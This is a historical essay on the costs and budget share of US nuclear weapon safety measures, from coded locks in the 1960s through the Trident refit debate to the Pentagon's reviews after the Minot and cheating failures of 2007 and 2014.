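Some people feared that hardware rushed out of development would make the weapons less reliable. Wiesner replied that the equipment and the method of installing it were simple, and that it was now "generally agreed" that the locks would not reduce the weapons' inherent reliability. A weapon would still fail to work if the number to unlock it never arrived. He treated this as a problem of communication and management, whose difficulty depended on how high in the chain of command the number was kept. If necessary, headquarters could release the numbers to the American officer guarding the weapons, which would restore the earlier level of readiness.

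The Joint Committee had asked for the locks but was not satisfied. At a closed session of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) that September, Holifield said the administration had gone further than the inspectors intended. The inspectors had wanted to keep weapons out of the wrong hands in allied countries. He thought a lock might only get in the way on American ships, where no foreigner could get at the weapons. The committee also wanted some experience with the devices before the government put them on everything.

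General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed. He accepted that locks were useful in some places, but communications would be unreliable in a nuclear war. If the government rushed the locks into service and an explosion then destroyed the headquarters holding the codes, American troops might have weapons they could not fire.

This is the always/never conflict again, and Wiesner's reply does not fully resolve it. Releasing the codes early would meet Lemnitzer's objection, but it would also remove much of the protection against unauthorized use in a crisis, which was the third aim and the main reason for locking American weapons. A commander would have to choose between readiness and restraint during the crisis itself.

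Holifield and Wiesner disagreed about whom to fear. Option III dealt with the danger of an unstable ally for $10.2 million. The extra $13.2 million was justified if the danger also included an American officer under fire who had lost touch with his superiors. Kennedy sided with Wiesner in his order. Neither argument depended on the price. The generals were worried about delay and lost readiness, which the estimate does not include.

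### The spread of coded locks

The programme was still urgent in March 1963, when the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top priority. Installation may have taken longer than Wiesner expected. His schedule ended in August 1964, but on 22 July the Department of Defense was still sending the White House modified plans for several weapons, in its *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964).

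By the end of that year, the locks had a staff. Howard (1964), in *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee*, described a procedure that used two teams to manage the codes. Wiesner had priced the locks as a single sum, but this work continues for as long as the locks are in use, and the warhead budget still pays for it.

Wiesner had also urged the government to build an improved electronic lock into all future weapons, so that a president would always have the option of using it. Coded control spread slowly beyond Europe. The Air Force's strategic bombs received locks later, and the Navy introduced coded controls on its missile submarines only in the 1990s.

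The Minuteman, a long-range missile that the Air Force kept in underground silos in the United States, was an early test of whether coded locks would spread beyond the weapons in NATO. In August 1963, the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision on adding one until a feasibility report was ready. The missiles eventually got a coded control in their launch system rather than a lock inside the warhead.

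Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the 1970s who became a prominent critic of nuclear policy, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command then set the codes to a row of zeros and left them that way until 1977, so that nothing would slow a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair's experience in the launch centres and the Air Force's obvious interest in denying the story lend his account some support, but they do not settle the dispute.

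The safety share of the budget would be the same whether or not Blair was right, because the government would have bought the same equipment and paid the same people. If he was right, that equipment provided almost no protection for years, and a count of safety spending would not show it.

### Britain's reliance on procedure

NSAM 160 covered American warheads assigned to British forces, but not those Britain built itself. In 2007 the BBC reported that Solly Zuckerman, the government's chief scientific adviser, had recommended coded locks in 1966 and that the Royal Navy had resisted. The Navy thought it insulting to suggest that senior officers might defy clear orders. The Royal Air Force armed Britain's air-dropped nuclear bombs with a plain key and no code until the last of them were retired in 1998.

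British missile submarines also work without a code from shore. They rely instead on checking orders and requiring several crew members to act together. Lemnitzer's objection is most serious here, because a submarine has to be able to retaliate after an attack has destroyed the government at home, and a lock that depended on a message from London would prevent that.

Britain therefore presumably spent close to nothing on coded locks for its own weapons. It still spent money on use control, because the navy has to choose, train and supervise crews, but those costs are part of the navy's ordinary running expenses. A comparison based on hardware would make the United States look far more careful than Britain. Some of that difference is real, because procedures that require several people to agree protect less well against a whole crew that has wrongly persuaded itself that the order to fire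 would have come. They do protect well against one disturbed individual, which was Wiesner's first concern.

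## Refits for fire and crash safety, 1968 to 1994

Coded locks do little to make a bomb safer in a burning aircraft. In the late 1960s two bomber crashes scattered plutonium over allied territory, and within a few years American engineers had worked out how to make warheads much less dangerous in a crash or fire. Putting these improvements into weapons already in service took far longer. The government published few prices for the work, and it never carried out the largest refit with a public cost estimate, which was for the warheads on Trident submarines.

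### Palomares and Thule

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with the tanker refuelling it above Palomares, a village in southern Spain. Three of the bombs fell on land, and the conventional explosive in two of them went off. The fourth fell into the sea, and the Navy searched for nearly three months before recovering it. On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out in the cabin of another B-52 near Thule, in Greenland. The crew bailed out, the aircraft hit the sea ice, and the conventional explosive in all four of its bombs went off.

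Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both spread plutonium, which can cause cancer when inhaled as fine dust. In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a critical review for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) notes that both crashes happened in thinly populated places and exposed few members of the public. He thinks the clean-up crews, whose health nobody had studied, probably faced more danger because they were unlikely to have had good training or equipment.

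An explosion produces much more of this fine dust than a fire. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of an expert panel, estimated that if a typical warhead's conventional explosive went off, it could contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres downwind, while a fire would contaminate about one. Estimates for cleaning up the larger area varied greatly but started at around half a billion dollars. The panel did not give the cleanup costs for Palomares and Thule, which would be a poor guide to the cost of an accident near a city.

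The cost of cleaning up after accidents doesn't belong in the safety share, because counting it would let a country raise its share by having more accidents. It does matter in deciding how much prevention is worth, as became clear in the later argument over Trident.

### Stray electricity and sensitive explosive

In a crash or fire, stray current might set off a warhead's detonators together, as they would fire in war, which could cause a full nuclear explosion. Enhanced nuclear detonation safety (ENDS), which Sandia developed in 1972, keeps stray current out by placing the electrical parts critical to detonation behind barriers. Power can reach them only through two switches called stronglinks. One closes when an operator supplies a specific coded input, and the other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as the spin of a falling bomb.

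The two stronglinks together are meant to meet the one-in-a-million limit for accidents, but extreme heat or crushing might still defeat both. So the designers added a weaklink, which disables the warhead under less stress than the stronglinks can withstand.

The other danger is that the explosive goes off without any electricity, as it did at Palomares. This is unlikely to produce a nuclear yield if the warhead is one-point safe, but it scatters plutonium. Insensitive high explosive greatly reduces the risk. According to the panel, an impact at about 100 miles an hour can detonate conventional high explosive, but the insensitive kind needs 1,200 or 1,300. About a thousandth of an ounce of another explosive can also set off the conventional kind, compared with more than four ounces for the insensitive kind.

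Stronglinks and insensitive explosive cannot replace each other. Stronglinks cannot prevent a fuel fire from heating conventional explosive until it detonates. Insensitive explosive must still detonate when its own detonators fire, so it gives no protection if stray current reaches them.

A third feature, the fire-resistant pit, encloses the plutonium in a shell that can contain it when molten for several hours in an aircraft fuel fire. The shell helps little if the surrounding explosive detonates, so it makes sense only in a warhead that already has insensitive explosive. Burning missile propellant may also be too hot for the shell to withstand.

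Some remedies are much harder than others to add to an existing weapon. ENDS mostly involves the electrical parts, which Sandia modified fairly routinely. Insensitive explosive has about two-thirds as much energy per pound as the conventional kind, so a warhead needs more of it, and designers have to redesign the nuclear parts around the larger charge. Mello argues that the result is in effect a new weapon.

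### Eleven years before the first refit

ENDS entered service in 1977 on a new bomb, the B61-5, and insensitive explosive followed in 1979. Many older weapons had neither.

In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice-president at Sandia, wrote to warn the Atomic Energy Commission that some weapons on alert aircraft did not meet modern safety standards. In *Command and Control* (2013), a history of nuclear weapon accidents, Eric Schlosser describes the letter and the long campaign by Sandia's Robert Peurifoy to have such weapons refitted or retired.

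In 1985 a presidential task group under William Clark, a former national security adviser, found that engineers had identified in 1973 ways to make the stockpile safer. The group called it "distressing" that nobody began modifying weapons until 1984.

The House Armed Services Committee panel, which quoted this finding five years later, gave several reasons for the delay. The armed services wanted the most explosive power for the least weight, and missiles with the longest possible range. They believed existing designs and handling rules were safe enough. Their policy was "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", which gave them considerable room to put operational requirements ahead of safety. The programme for improving stockpiled weapons also had a limited budget and gave priority to producing new ones.

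The emphasis on new weapons also slowed refits, because refitting an old weapon looks like a waste of money if a safer replacement is due in a few years. But replacements arrive late or not at all, and in the meantime the old weapon stays in service.

Bombers on alert carried the short-range attack missile, or SRAM-A, with a warhead that lacked ENDS. The bombers stood fuelled and loaded near runways, and crews regularly practised starting the engines. The panel feared that a fire during a drill, or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber, might scatter plutonium or even cause a nuclear detonation. In September 1980 an engine fire burned for hours on a loaded B-52 at Grand Forks, North Dakota. According to Schlosser, the wind kept the flames away from the weapons. The missile nevertheless stayed on alert for almost another decade, and the government eventually cancelled its planned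 replacement, SRAM II.

At the start of 1990, 52 percent of American nuclear weapons had ENDS and 25 percent had insensitive explosive. ENDS had entered service 13 years earlier, so its share had grown by about four percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have reached the whole stockpile in about 2002, thirty years after Sandia developed it.

The panel's public report gives no price per weapon for the missing refits and no budget for the stockpile improvement programme, so the safety share of the warhead budget in those years can't be calculated from it. The panel did call ENDS "relatively simple and inexpensive", which suggests that cost was not the main obstacle. The Pentagon was buying thousands of new warheads and missiles at the time and gave the refits lower priority.

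### The Drell panel

The problem had become public by the spring of 1990. In June Defence Secretary Dick Cheney took the SRAM-A off alert bombers, and the military modified some nuclear artillery shells. The House Armed Services Committee, joined by its Senate counterpart, asked three physicists for an independent review. Sidney Drell of Stanford chaired it, joined by John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had won a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. They were to examine how the government checked weapon safety, whether its criteria were right, and whether existing and planned weapons met them. They put their answers on individual weapons in a classified section.

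They found that for some warheads in the stockpile, the risk of an unintended nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. Designers had calculated accidents in two dimensions until about 1987, when faster supercomputers allowed more realistic calculations in three. These showed that the older models had been inadequate and sometimes misleading. The finding recalls experiments in the late 1950s, which had shown how much could depend on where the explosive began to detonate. The money for the new calculations went to computers and physicists, and would appear in a budget as general weapons research.

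The panel made four recommendations about the weapons themselves:

- Equip every weapon with ENDS, and give every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft insensitive explosive and a fire-resistant pit.
- Review whether to keep missiles whose warheads lack the last two features, or whose propellant can detonate close to the warhead.
- Gather enough data on how weapons behave in accidents to support design choices.
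- Make safety the top priority of the weapons programme, and fund research on safer designs.

Seven more recommendations dealt with organisation and would have cost very little. For instance, the committee that raised safety concerns about weapons was chaired by a one-star admiral and had some two-star officers among its members. The panel thought this put the chairman's career in conflict with his duty, and wanted the job open to civilians. It also proposed that "red teams" look for dangers in each weapon, with no members from the group developing it. It said that in a dispute, someone should have to prove the weapon was safe, and that a lack of evidence of danger should not be enough.

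Drell and his colleagues wanted the weapons programme to spend a larger share of its resources on safety, but they said the programme itself did not have to grow. They expected its budget to shrink. They did not name a figure for the safety share, and their public report does not estimate the existing one. They wrote that the question "How safe is safe enough?" had no clear answer. They advised improving safety until even a major commitment of money and a real sacrifice in performance would bring only marginal gains.

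### The Trident warhead

The hardest case was the W88, a powerful new warhead for the Trident II D5 missile. In 1983 the Defence and Energy Departments agreed to put insensitive explosive in new weapons unless military requirements ruled it out. That same year, they decided to use conventional explosive in the W88.

The exception arose first from the submarine's launch tubes, which were already a fixed size. The Navy wanted the new missile to carry eight heavy warheads as far as its predecessor had carried eight light ones, about 7,600 kilometres. To save length, the engineers extended the missile's third stage up through the middle of the warhead section, so the warheads sat in a ring around a rocket motor with little spare room.

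The designers also chose a high-energy propellant for that motor. It gave about 4 percent more thrust per pound than a safer alternative, but it could detonate. If a crew dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might explode, throw fragments into the warheads and set off their conventional explosive. Because the fragments could strike at several points at once, the panel could not rule out a nuclear yield above the permitted four pounds of TNT.

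Insensitive explosive would have made the warheads heavier or less powerful. According to the panel, the Navy could have accepted a modest cut in each warhead's yield, a cut of perhaps 10 percent in the missile's range, or seven warheads per missile instead of eight. Changing the third-stage propellant would have reduced the range by less than 4 percent.

These sacrifices look small now, but in 1983 the Navy highly valued range because a longer-range missile gives a submarine more ocean to hide in. Officials also judged the safety gain almost insignificant, since crews handled the missiles at isolated bases and then took them out to sea.

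By 1990 the Cold War was ending, and few W88s were in service. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made their plutonium parts, had shut down. The panel called the decision whether to redesign the warhead a "tough choice" and left it to a further review. It had no estimates of how much a redesign would cost or how long it would take, so it asked for them.

### The price of a safer Trident

Harvey and Michalowski (1994), in *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, tried to supply the missing estimates. John Harvey, a physicist, ran the science programme at Stanford's arms control centre, and Stefan Michalowski had been a fellow there. They had no access to secret data and warned that their costs might be wrong by a factor of two. The main ones were:

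| Change | Development | Production |
|---|---|---|
| New third stage with safer propellant | $200–500 million, plus 5 to 15 test flights at $30 million each | $0.7 million per missile |
| Removing the third stage | about $500 million | $0.5 million per missile |
| New warhead with insensitive explosive | $500–750 million | $0.5 million per warhead |
| Adapting the unfinished SRAM II warhead | about $200 million | $0.5 million per warhead |

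They combined these into several packages for the D5 and the C4, an older Trident missile with the same dangerous layout. The packages would have cost $1.8 billion to $5 billion more than leaving the missiles alone and taken two to five years to develop.

The table also gives a rough price per weapon. Adapting the SRAM II warhead for the larger of Trident's two warhead casings and designing a new warhead for the smaller one would cost $700–950 million in development. Building 1,750 warheads, the limit for submarines under the START II arms treaty, would bring the total to about $1.6–1.8 billion, or roughly $1 million each. Building 3,500 would cost about $2.5–2.7 billion, or a little over $700,000 each.

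A Pentagon estimate was higher. According to Mello, John Deutch, a senior defence official, told a House panel in May 1993 that insensitive explosive for the W88 alone would cost more than $3 billion and was not worth it. That would be about $8 million for each of the 384 W88s the Navy had deployed by July 1991, so the estimate presumably covered more warheads or a new source of plutonium parts. Harvey and Michalowski's estimate excluded the cost of reopening or replacing Rocky Flats, which they said might be necessary.

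These figures yield a safety share, but only for a refit that was never bought. Harvey and Michalowski put the cost of the entire Trident programme at $150 billion, and their packages would have added between 1.2 and 3.3 percent to it. This ratio is fairer than most because the numerator and denominator both cover missiles and warheads over the life of the programme.

The refit could look like a small surcharge to the Navy, but it would have taken a much larger share of the Energy Department's warhead budget. Assuming that budget was roughly $4 billion a year in the early 1990s, Deutch's $3 billion equals 75 percent of one year's budget, or 7.5 percent a year if spread over ten years.

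The safety share of the refit also depends on how much of a new warhead's cost counts as safety spending. One possible rule comes from the Pentagon's 1984 directive on weapon safety, which defined a safety measure as something that exists "solely or principally" to provide nuclear safety. By that test, the whole cost of replacing a W88 would count, because the old warhead worked and safety was the only reason to replace it. If the government had built the W88 with insensitive explosive in the first place, only the extra cost would have counted, and it would have been much harder to find.

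### Was it worth the money?

Harvey and Michalowski also asked whether the refit was worth buying. Under their rule, a fix is worth buying if V ≤ C × P, where V is the cost of the fix, C is the loss from an accident, and P is the probability of that accident over the life of the programme without the fix.

For C, they imagined something close to the worst case at one of the two Trident bases, with plutonium drifting over a city and eventually killing 1,000 people. They added up the loss in billions of dollars:

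| Part of the loss | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths, at $1 million or $10 million each | 1 | 10 |
| Clean-up and legal costs | 5 | 20 |
| Damage to the Trident programme | 7.5 | 75 |
| Total | 13.5 | 105 |

They rounded the totals to $15 billion and $100 billion. A $3 billion fix would be worth buying if the probability of an accident was at least 20 percent on the low estimate of the loss, or 3 percent on the high one. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety*, another Stanford report, reached a similar but slightly more generous result, finding $1–5 billion "not unwarranted" if the chance of a serious accident over 30 years was between 1 and 10 percent.

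More than half of the loss in both columns comes from the Trident programme itself. The high estimate assumes that an accident would certainly end the programme and waste half of its $150 billion cost. The low estimate assumes a one-in-ten chance of this. Harvey and Michalowski included this loss because, they told the Stanford University News Service, Trident would have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War but very likely would not survive one in the 1990s.

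Still, the assumption is open to question. Some of the $150 billion had already been spent, so it should not count as a loss from cancelling the programme. The country would lose the future value of the submarines, which might be more or less than half their cost. Harvey and Michalowski themselves suggested that losing the submarines could make nuclear war more likely, which would be far worse than any waste of money.

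Without the programme, the loss falls to between $6 billion and $30 billion. Even on the high estimate, a $3 billion fix is then worth buying only if the probability of an accident is at least 10 percent, or at least 30 percent if only the deaths count. If each death is valued at $1 million, the fix would not be worth buying even if the accident were certain.

The number of deaths is also uncertain. *Notes on Trident Nuclear Weapons Safety* gives a range of 5 to 3,300 cancer deaths for a release of 10 kilograms of plutonium at the base in Georgia, with the wind blowing towards Jacksonville, 55 kilometres away. Because the wind often blows elsewhere, the rule should use the probability of an accident and a wind towards Jacksonville together, which is lower than the probability of an accident alone. The rule also assumes that the fix removes the whole risk. If it removed only half, the required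 probability would double.

Harvey and Michalowski acknowledged that nobody knew the probability. The historical record is of little help because the two American accidents in which an explosion scattered plutonium both involved bombers in flight, and a submarine base has different hazards. Harvey and Michalowski's range of 3 to 20 percent over 30 years works out at 0.1 to 0.7 percent a year.

Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel, two physicists whose estimate Mello reports, came to the opposite conclusion. For the sake of argument, they assumed a 0.1 percent chance each year of an accident upwind of Seattle that would also kill about 1,000 people, or an average of one death a year. They calculated that spending about $1 billion on insensitive explosive would cost around $100 million for each death prevented. Cancer screening cost between $20,000 and $140,000 per life saved. The $100 million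 figure seems to assume only about ten years of benefit. Over 30 years it would be about $33 million, still hundreds of times the cost of screening.

The two analyses hardly differ on the accident itself. Fetter and von Hippel counted lives, and by that measure the refit cost far more than it was worth. Harvey and Michalowski also counted the damage an accident would do to the government's other investments in Trident, and on their higher estimate of that damage, the refit's benefits roughly equaled its cost. I think the second approach is closer to how a government would experience the accident, but its result depends on a political forecast.

 

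Under Harvey and Michalowski's rule, the amount worth spending on safety rises with the cost of the programme when damage to the programme makes up most of the loss. If an accident would destroy half the programme's value and there were no other losses, the rule would justify spending a share of the programme's cost equal to half the probability of the accident. A 4 percent chance of an accident would justify a safety share of 2 percent, or $3 billion for Trident. The right share therefore varies with the programme's risk.

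### Procedures and retirements

The Navy had a much cheaper option. Its crews normally moved Trident missiles and lowered them into submarines with the warheads already attached. The House Armed Services Committee panel pointed out that attaching the warheads after loading would prevent a loading accident of the kind it feared from setting them off. The Navy soon changed its procedure, according to Mello. The change must have taken some extra time and labour, but he gives no figure for it.

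The Navy's change to its loading procedure weakened the case for the refit. Harvey and Michalowski's rule compares a fix with taking no precautions at all, but after the change the refit could reduce only the risk that remained. Mello thought the change had made the accident at least ten times less likely, which would make each life saved by the refit at least ten times as expensive. That was a rough guess, and he opposed new warhead work, but it is hard to dispute that the change raised the refit's cost per life saved.

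Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at Livermore, had considered both kinds of remedy in *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), a report that members of Congress requested. He estimated that bringing the stockpile up to modern safety standards would take 10 to 20 nuclear tests, leaving aside the older weapons already due to retire. Mello reports that Kidder preferred to keep bombs and missiles off aircraft in peacetime. This would protect against crashes without any new warheads and save money.

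President Bush did much the same in September 1991, when he took the strategic bombers off alert and had their weapons put into storage. He acted mainly to reduce the danger of war as the Soviet Union weakened, so the move is hard to classify as a safety measure in a budget. But it removed most of the risk that the panel had wanted to reduce with a new explosive and fire-resistant pits. The Air Force had already concluded that adding such pits to bombs with the other safety features would create more risk than it removed.

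Arms cuts also changed the argument about Trident's performance. Harvey and Michalowski calculated that a D5 with one warhead fewer would fly about 9 percent farther, while safer propellant in the third stage would reduce its range by less than 3 percent. START II would probably have removed four of the eight warheads, giving the missile more than enough margin in range for safety features. But by then the United States had stopped nuclear testing, and a new warhead needed tests. Drell himself, writing with Peurifoy, came to oppose changing the nuclear parts of existing warheads under a test ban. If Trident turned out to need safety changes, they preferred to modify the missile, for example with blast shielding or a safer third stage.

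The Navy told the Senate in May 1993 that insensitive explosive would not make the W88 safer. The Navy was not neutral, since it had chosen the original design and would have faced the disruption of replacing it. But the Pentagon and the Energy Department agreed that no change was needed, and the W88 kept its conventional explosive.

The government retired most of the older weapons that had never received ENDS. Harold Smith, the Pentagon's senior nuclear weapons official, told Congress in 1994 that the stockpile was becoming safer "simply because we are retiring older weapons". Two types without the full system remained in 1995, the W62 missile warhead and the B53 bomb. The government dismantled the last W62 in 2010 and the last B53 in 2011, 39 years after Sandia developed ENDS.

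## Spending after the failures of 2007 and 2014

Refits and retirements made American warheads less dangerous in a crash or fire, but safety still depended on people following procedures. In August 2007 the Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for about 36 hours because four groups of people failed to check what they were handling. In early 2014 it discovered that missile officers had been cheating on their proficiency exams. The government ordered reviews after both failures, and after the second it also promised billions of dollars, only part of which was for safety.

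### The flight from Minot

In 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana. Crews at Minot removed the warheads, and B-52 bombers carried the missiles, six under each wing on a rack called a pylon. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), an inquiry by outside advisers to the Pentagon, describes how the flight of 30 August went wrong. The maintenance squadron had replaced one of the two scheduled pylons with another whose missiles had parts closer to their expiry dates. It changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used in their daily work, and one of the pylons listed in those documents still had its nuclear warheads.

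A cruise missile with a live warhead looks the same from the outside as one with a dummy. The procedure therefore required four groups to check the payloads:

- The breakout crew, which opened the storage building, had to check every missile inside before anyone did anything else. This should take about 45 minutes, but crews had got into the habit of hitching up the trailer while the check was still under way.
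- The convoy crew had to check the missiles before towing them to the aircraft.
- The crew chief had to check them before accepting the load.
- The aircrew had to check every missile on both pylons. An officer looked at only one pylon, which held the inert missiles, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*.

The armed missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew followed the procedure and found the warheads.

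Minot had also let other precautions lapse. Crews had once marked inert missiles with placards on several sides of the pylon and orange cones around it, but by 2007 they used a single sheet of paper. The Air Force no longer required crews to sign for bomber weapons by serial number at each handover, though it kept that rule for the warheads of long-range missiles. Some crew members did not think an instruction to "verify" a payload meant looking at it.

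These precautions cost very little. The Defense Science Board blamed much of the problem on declining attention to nuclear weapons since the Cold War. In 1990 a four-star general ran Strategic Air Command, which dealt mainly with nuclear weapons. By 2007, in most of the relevant headquarters, the most senior person who worked on them every day was a colonel, a Navy captain or a mid-level civil servant. B-52 and weapons-handling crews estimated that they spent 5 to 20 percent of their time on the nuclear mission, and the course for new bomber crews included no nuclear training flights.

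The board made 16 recommendations. Most were about who should be in charge and what they should have to check. These would have cost little, like the organisational changes that the Drell panel proposed in 1990. Several official reports had warned of the same decline since 1995, with little lasting effect.

As with the Minuteman launch codes, the safety share for 2007 would have been the same whether or not the four groups made their checks.

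### The Schlesinger task force

In March 2008 the Pentagon discovered that the Air Force had mistakenly sent ballistic missile parts to Taiwan two years earlier. Defence Secretary Robert Gates removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads, and in June he asked James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, to lead a task force on how the Defence Department managed nuclear weapons. Schlesinger had 60 days to report on the Air Force and 120 to report on the whole department, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Management panel recommends changes*.

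The task force's first report, in September, found an "unambiguous, dramatic and unacceptable decline" in the Air Force's commitment to its nuclear mission. It contained 33 recommendations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Schlesinger's team wanted a single command to manage that mission, according to Government Executive's *Panel recommends major changes to Air Force structure* (2008). The Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons Management (2008) delivered its second report, on the whole Defense Department, in December.

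Gates wanted the task force to help the public trust that the department handled nuclear weapons safely, and to help other countries understand the continuing role and credibility of the American deterrent. The Federation of American Scientists' critical commentary, *The Minot Investigations*, argued that Schlesinger's team had taken the second aim too far and moved from fixing problems to promoting nuclear weapons. Supporters could reply that crews who think their work is unimportant are more likely to skip checks. Still, some of what the government did after a safety failure was meant to strengthen the nuclear mission itself, and a budget analyst would have trouble separating that from the safety fixes.

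Government Executive's *Air Force to strengthen inspections and expand training for nuclear mission* (2008) reported that the task force also thought inspections were too rare and not thorough enough. Larry Welch, the retired general who had led the Defense Science Board's inquiry, had already told the Senate that the scope of inspections was "too thin". The Air Force responded with many more inspections. Kristensen's *Defense Science Board* reported that three and a half years after the Minot flight, the board was advising the Air Force to cut them back.

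### Cheating and the reviews of 2014

The cheating took place at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, among the officers who stand ready to launch long-range missiles. The exams were supposed to show whether officers knew their job, but careers had come to depend on the results, and officers felt they had to score 100 percent every time to advance. Many also badly wanted the lighter schedule that came with promotion to instructor, which cut their shifts in the underground launch centres from eight a month to two. At around the same time, the Navy found cheating among sailors at a reactor training site in South Carolina.

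The cheating itself put no weapon at risk, but it showed that test scores were a poor guide to the state of the force. PBS's *Cheating nuclear force rated thoroughly professional 2013* reported that a 2013 assessment had called the missile force "thoroughly professional".

In February 2014, Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces, covering personnel, training, testing, command oversight, performance and investment. Madelyn Creedon, a senior Pentagon official, led the internal review with an admiral and a senior enlisted adviser. Welch and retired admiral John Harvey led the independent one.

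Welch and Harvey's report (Department of Defense, 2014) concluded that the nuclear forces were still doing their job but had used up any spare capacity. Senior leaders said the mission came first, yet crews lacked parts, equipment and experienced colleagues. Commanders demanded perfection even in trivial matters, and units had come to treat passing inspections as their mission.

The internal review remains classified, but the Department of Defense's *Summary of DoD Internal Nuclear Enterprise Review* (2014) reports similar findings. Creedon's team also found that earlier fixes had made some known problems worse, and that everyone in the field knew about other problems that nobody had reported to the leadership.

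The Pentagon first said that the two reviews had made more than 100 recommendations. Its analysts later counted 175, including some from a memorandum by the head of Strategic Command, which plans for the use of nuclear weapons.

### Hagel's 10 percent

When Hagel announced the results in November 2014, a reporter asked what the changes would cost. Hagel replied that the Pentagon's nuclear spending was $15–16 billion a year and would probably need a 10 percent increase for each of the next five years, according to Ploughshares Fund's *Pentagon Report*.

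If he meant that each year's budget would be 10 percent above the existing level, the increase would be $1.5–1.6 billion a year, or $7.5–8 billion over five years, but if he meant that the budget would grow by 10 percent every year, the five-year total would be about $26–27 billion. Later figures fit the smaller sum. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Air Force and Navy Nuclear Programs* (2015), Senator Jeff Sessions put the increase at up to $8 billion and asked whether the Pentagon could get the same improvements for less. Arms Control Today's *Budget Speeds Cruise Missile Development* also gave $8 billion over five years, while The Washington Times' *10 billion needed upgrade nuclear weapons systems* put it at nearly $10 billion.

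The 10 percent applied only to the Pentagon's own nuclear spending. The National Nuclear Security Administration separately requested $8.9 billion for 2016. Hagel's increase was between 6 and 7 percent of the two budgets combined.

The Air Force had already moved $161 million in 2014 and found another $150 million for 2015 to deal with the most urgent shortages, according to the Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet*. Each sum was about 1 percent of the Pentagon's annual nuclear spending. Some of the money paid for new vehicles and guards' equipment, and some for the launch centres' first deep clean.

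The table groups the main items the Pentagon funded or planned by primary purpose. It draws on the fact sheet and on *Budget Reaffirms Commitment to Nuclear Enterprise*, Air & Space Forces Magazine's account of the 2016 budget request.

| Main purpose | Items |
|---|---|
| Safety and security | Helicopters for the missile fields' guards, better weapon storage at four sites, new vans for moving warheads, cameras at the missile fields, guards' equipment |
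| Readiness | About 2,450 civilian workers for Navy shipyards and refit facilities, launch-centre equipment, missile maintenance, more training equipment for missile crews |
| Pay and careers | Bonuses for nuclear jobs, scholarships for future missile officers |
| New weapons and parts | Early work on a replacement for the Minuteman missile, new missile fuzes |

Some spending does not fit neatly into any row. The Air Force added about 1,100 posts across operations, maintenance and security. Maintenance crews at three missile bases had been sharing one wrench for attaching and removing warheads, which they sent from base to base by FedEx. Buying more wrenches would let them work faster, and probably more safely.

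The Pentagon's announcements did not separate safety from other spending in the increase, so the safety share of the new money is unknown. The Air Force added $5.6 billion to its plans for 2016 to 2020, but Bradley (2015), in *SecAF*, reported this as one sum for morale, equipment and modernisation.

Safety's share of spending depends on how the new money was divided. Suppose safety made up 10 percent of the Pentagon's nuclear spending before the 10 percent increase. Its share would rise to 18 percent (20 divided by 110) if all the new money went to safety, and fall to 9 percent (10 divided by 110) if none did. A government could therefore respond to a safety failure with a large increase in nuclear spending and end up with a lower safety share.

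### Closed recommendations and unmeasured results

Hagel acknowledged that nobody had properly followed up earlier reviews. He told the Pentagon's cost analysts to track every recommendation and find out whether the changes worked. They split the 175 recommendations into 247 tasks for particular services or offices. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, followed their progress.

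GAO's *Department of Defense Nuclear Enterprise Reviews*, from July 2016, sorts the recommendations by type. Only 13 of the 175 were classed as "investment" and another 30 as operations and maintenance. Another 34 concerned policy and accountability, 33 personnel, 15 the programme for screening people who work with nuclear weapons, and 13 inspections and visits. Many of these would also cost money, but they could not be carried out with more money alone.

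The Pentagon had closed 20 of the 247 tasks by April 2016 and 165, or 67 percent, by May 2021. It sometimes closed a task without doing what the reviewers had asked. For example, they had wanted one senior official to oversee all nuclear forces, but the Pentagon closed that recommendation because Hagel had set up a committee of senior leaders instead. The Pentagon disbanded the committee in January 2021.

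Yisroel Brumer, whose team of analysts tracked the changes, told the Senate in 2015 that it was easy to confirm equipment had arrived but much harder to measure a change in culture. To assess progress on many recommendations, the Pentagon relied on surveys of morale and command climate. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021) found these surveys unreliable because of data-entry errors, missing data and low response rates. The report concluded that the Pentagon could not effectively measure its progress or tell whether it had fixed the underlying problems.

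In October 2022 the Pentagon asked its offices to reconsider their measures for the recommendations still open, and GAO closed its own recommendation on the subject. That improved the process but did not show that the nuclear forces had become safer. In 2016 the Pentagon's analysts had expected that carrying out most of the recommendations and measuring their effects would take 15 years.

### Costs outside the safety budget

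Some of the largest costs of safety are staff hours, which budgets include in ordinary pay. In 2013 the missile wing at Minot had 32 inspections and similar exercises, which took more than 100 days. Welch and Harvey counted 293 days of work by squadron commanders and more senior officers, more than one person's working year. One inspection of an Air Force wing in the United States could involve 90 inspectors.

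Screening also takes time. About 17,000 people were in the Personnel Reliability Program, which checks whether those who work with nuclear weapons are fit to do so. Some units with special conditions turned away 40 to 50 percent of the people assigned to them, and each rejection could leave a post empty for 60 to 90 days. If anyone separated out a safety budget, it would include the cost of the screening staff but not the extra work for everyone else.

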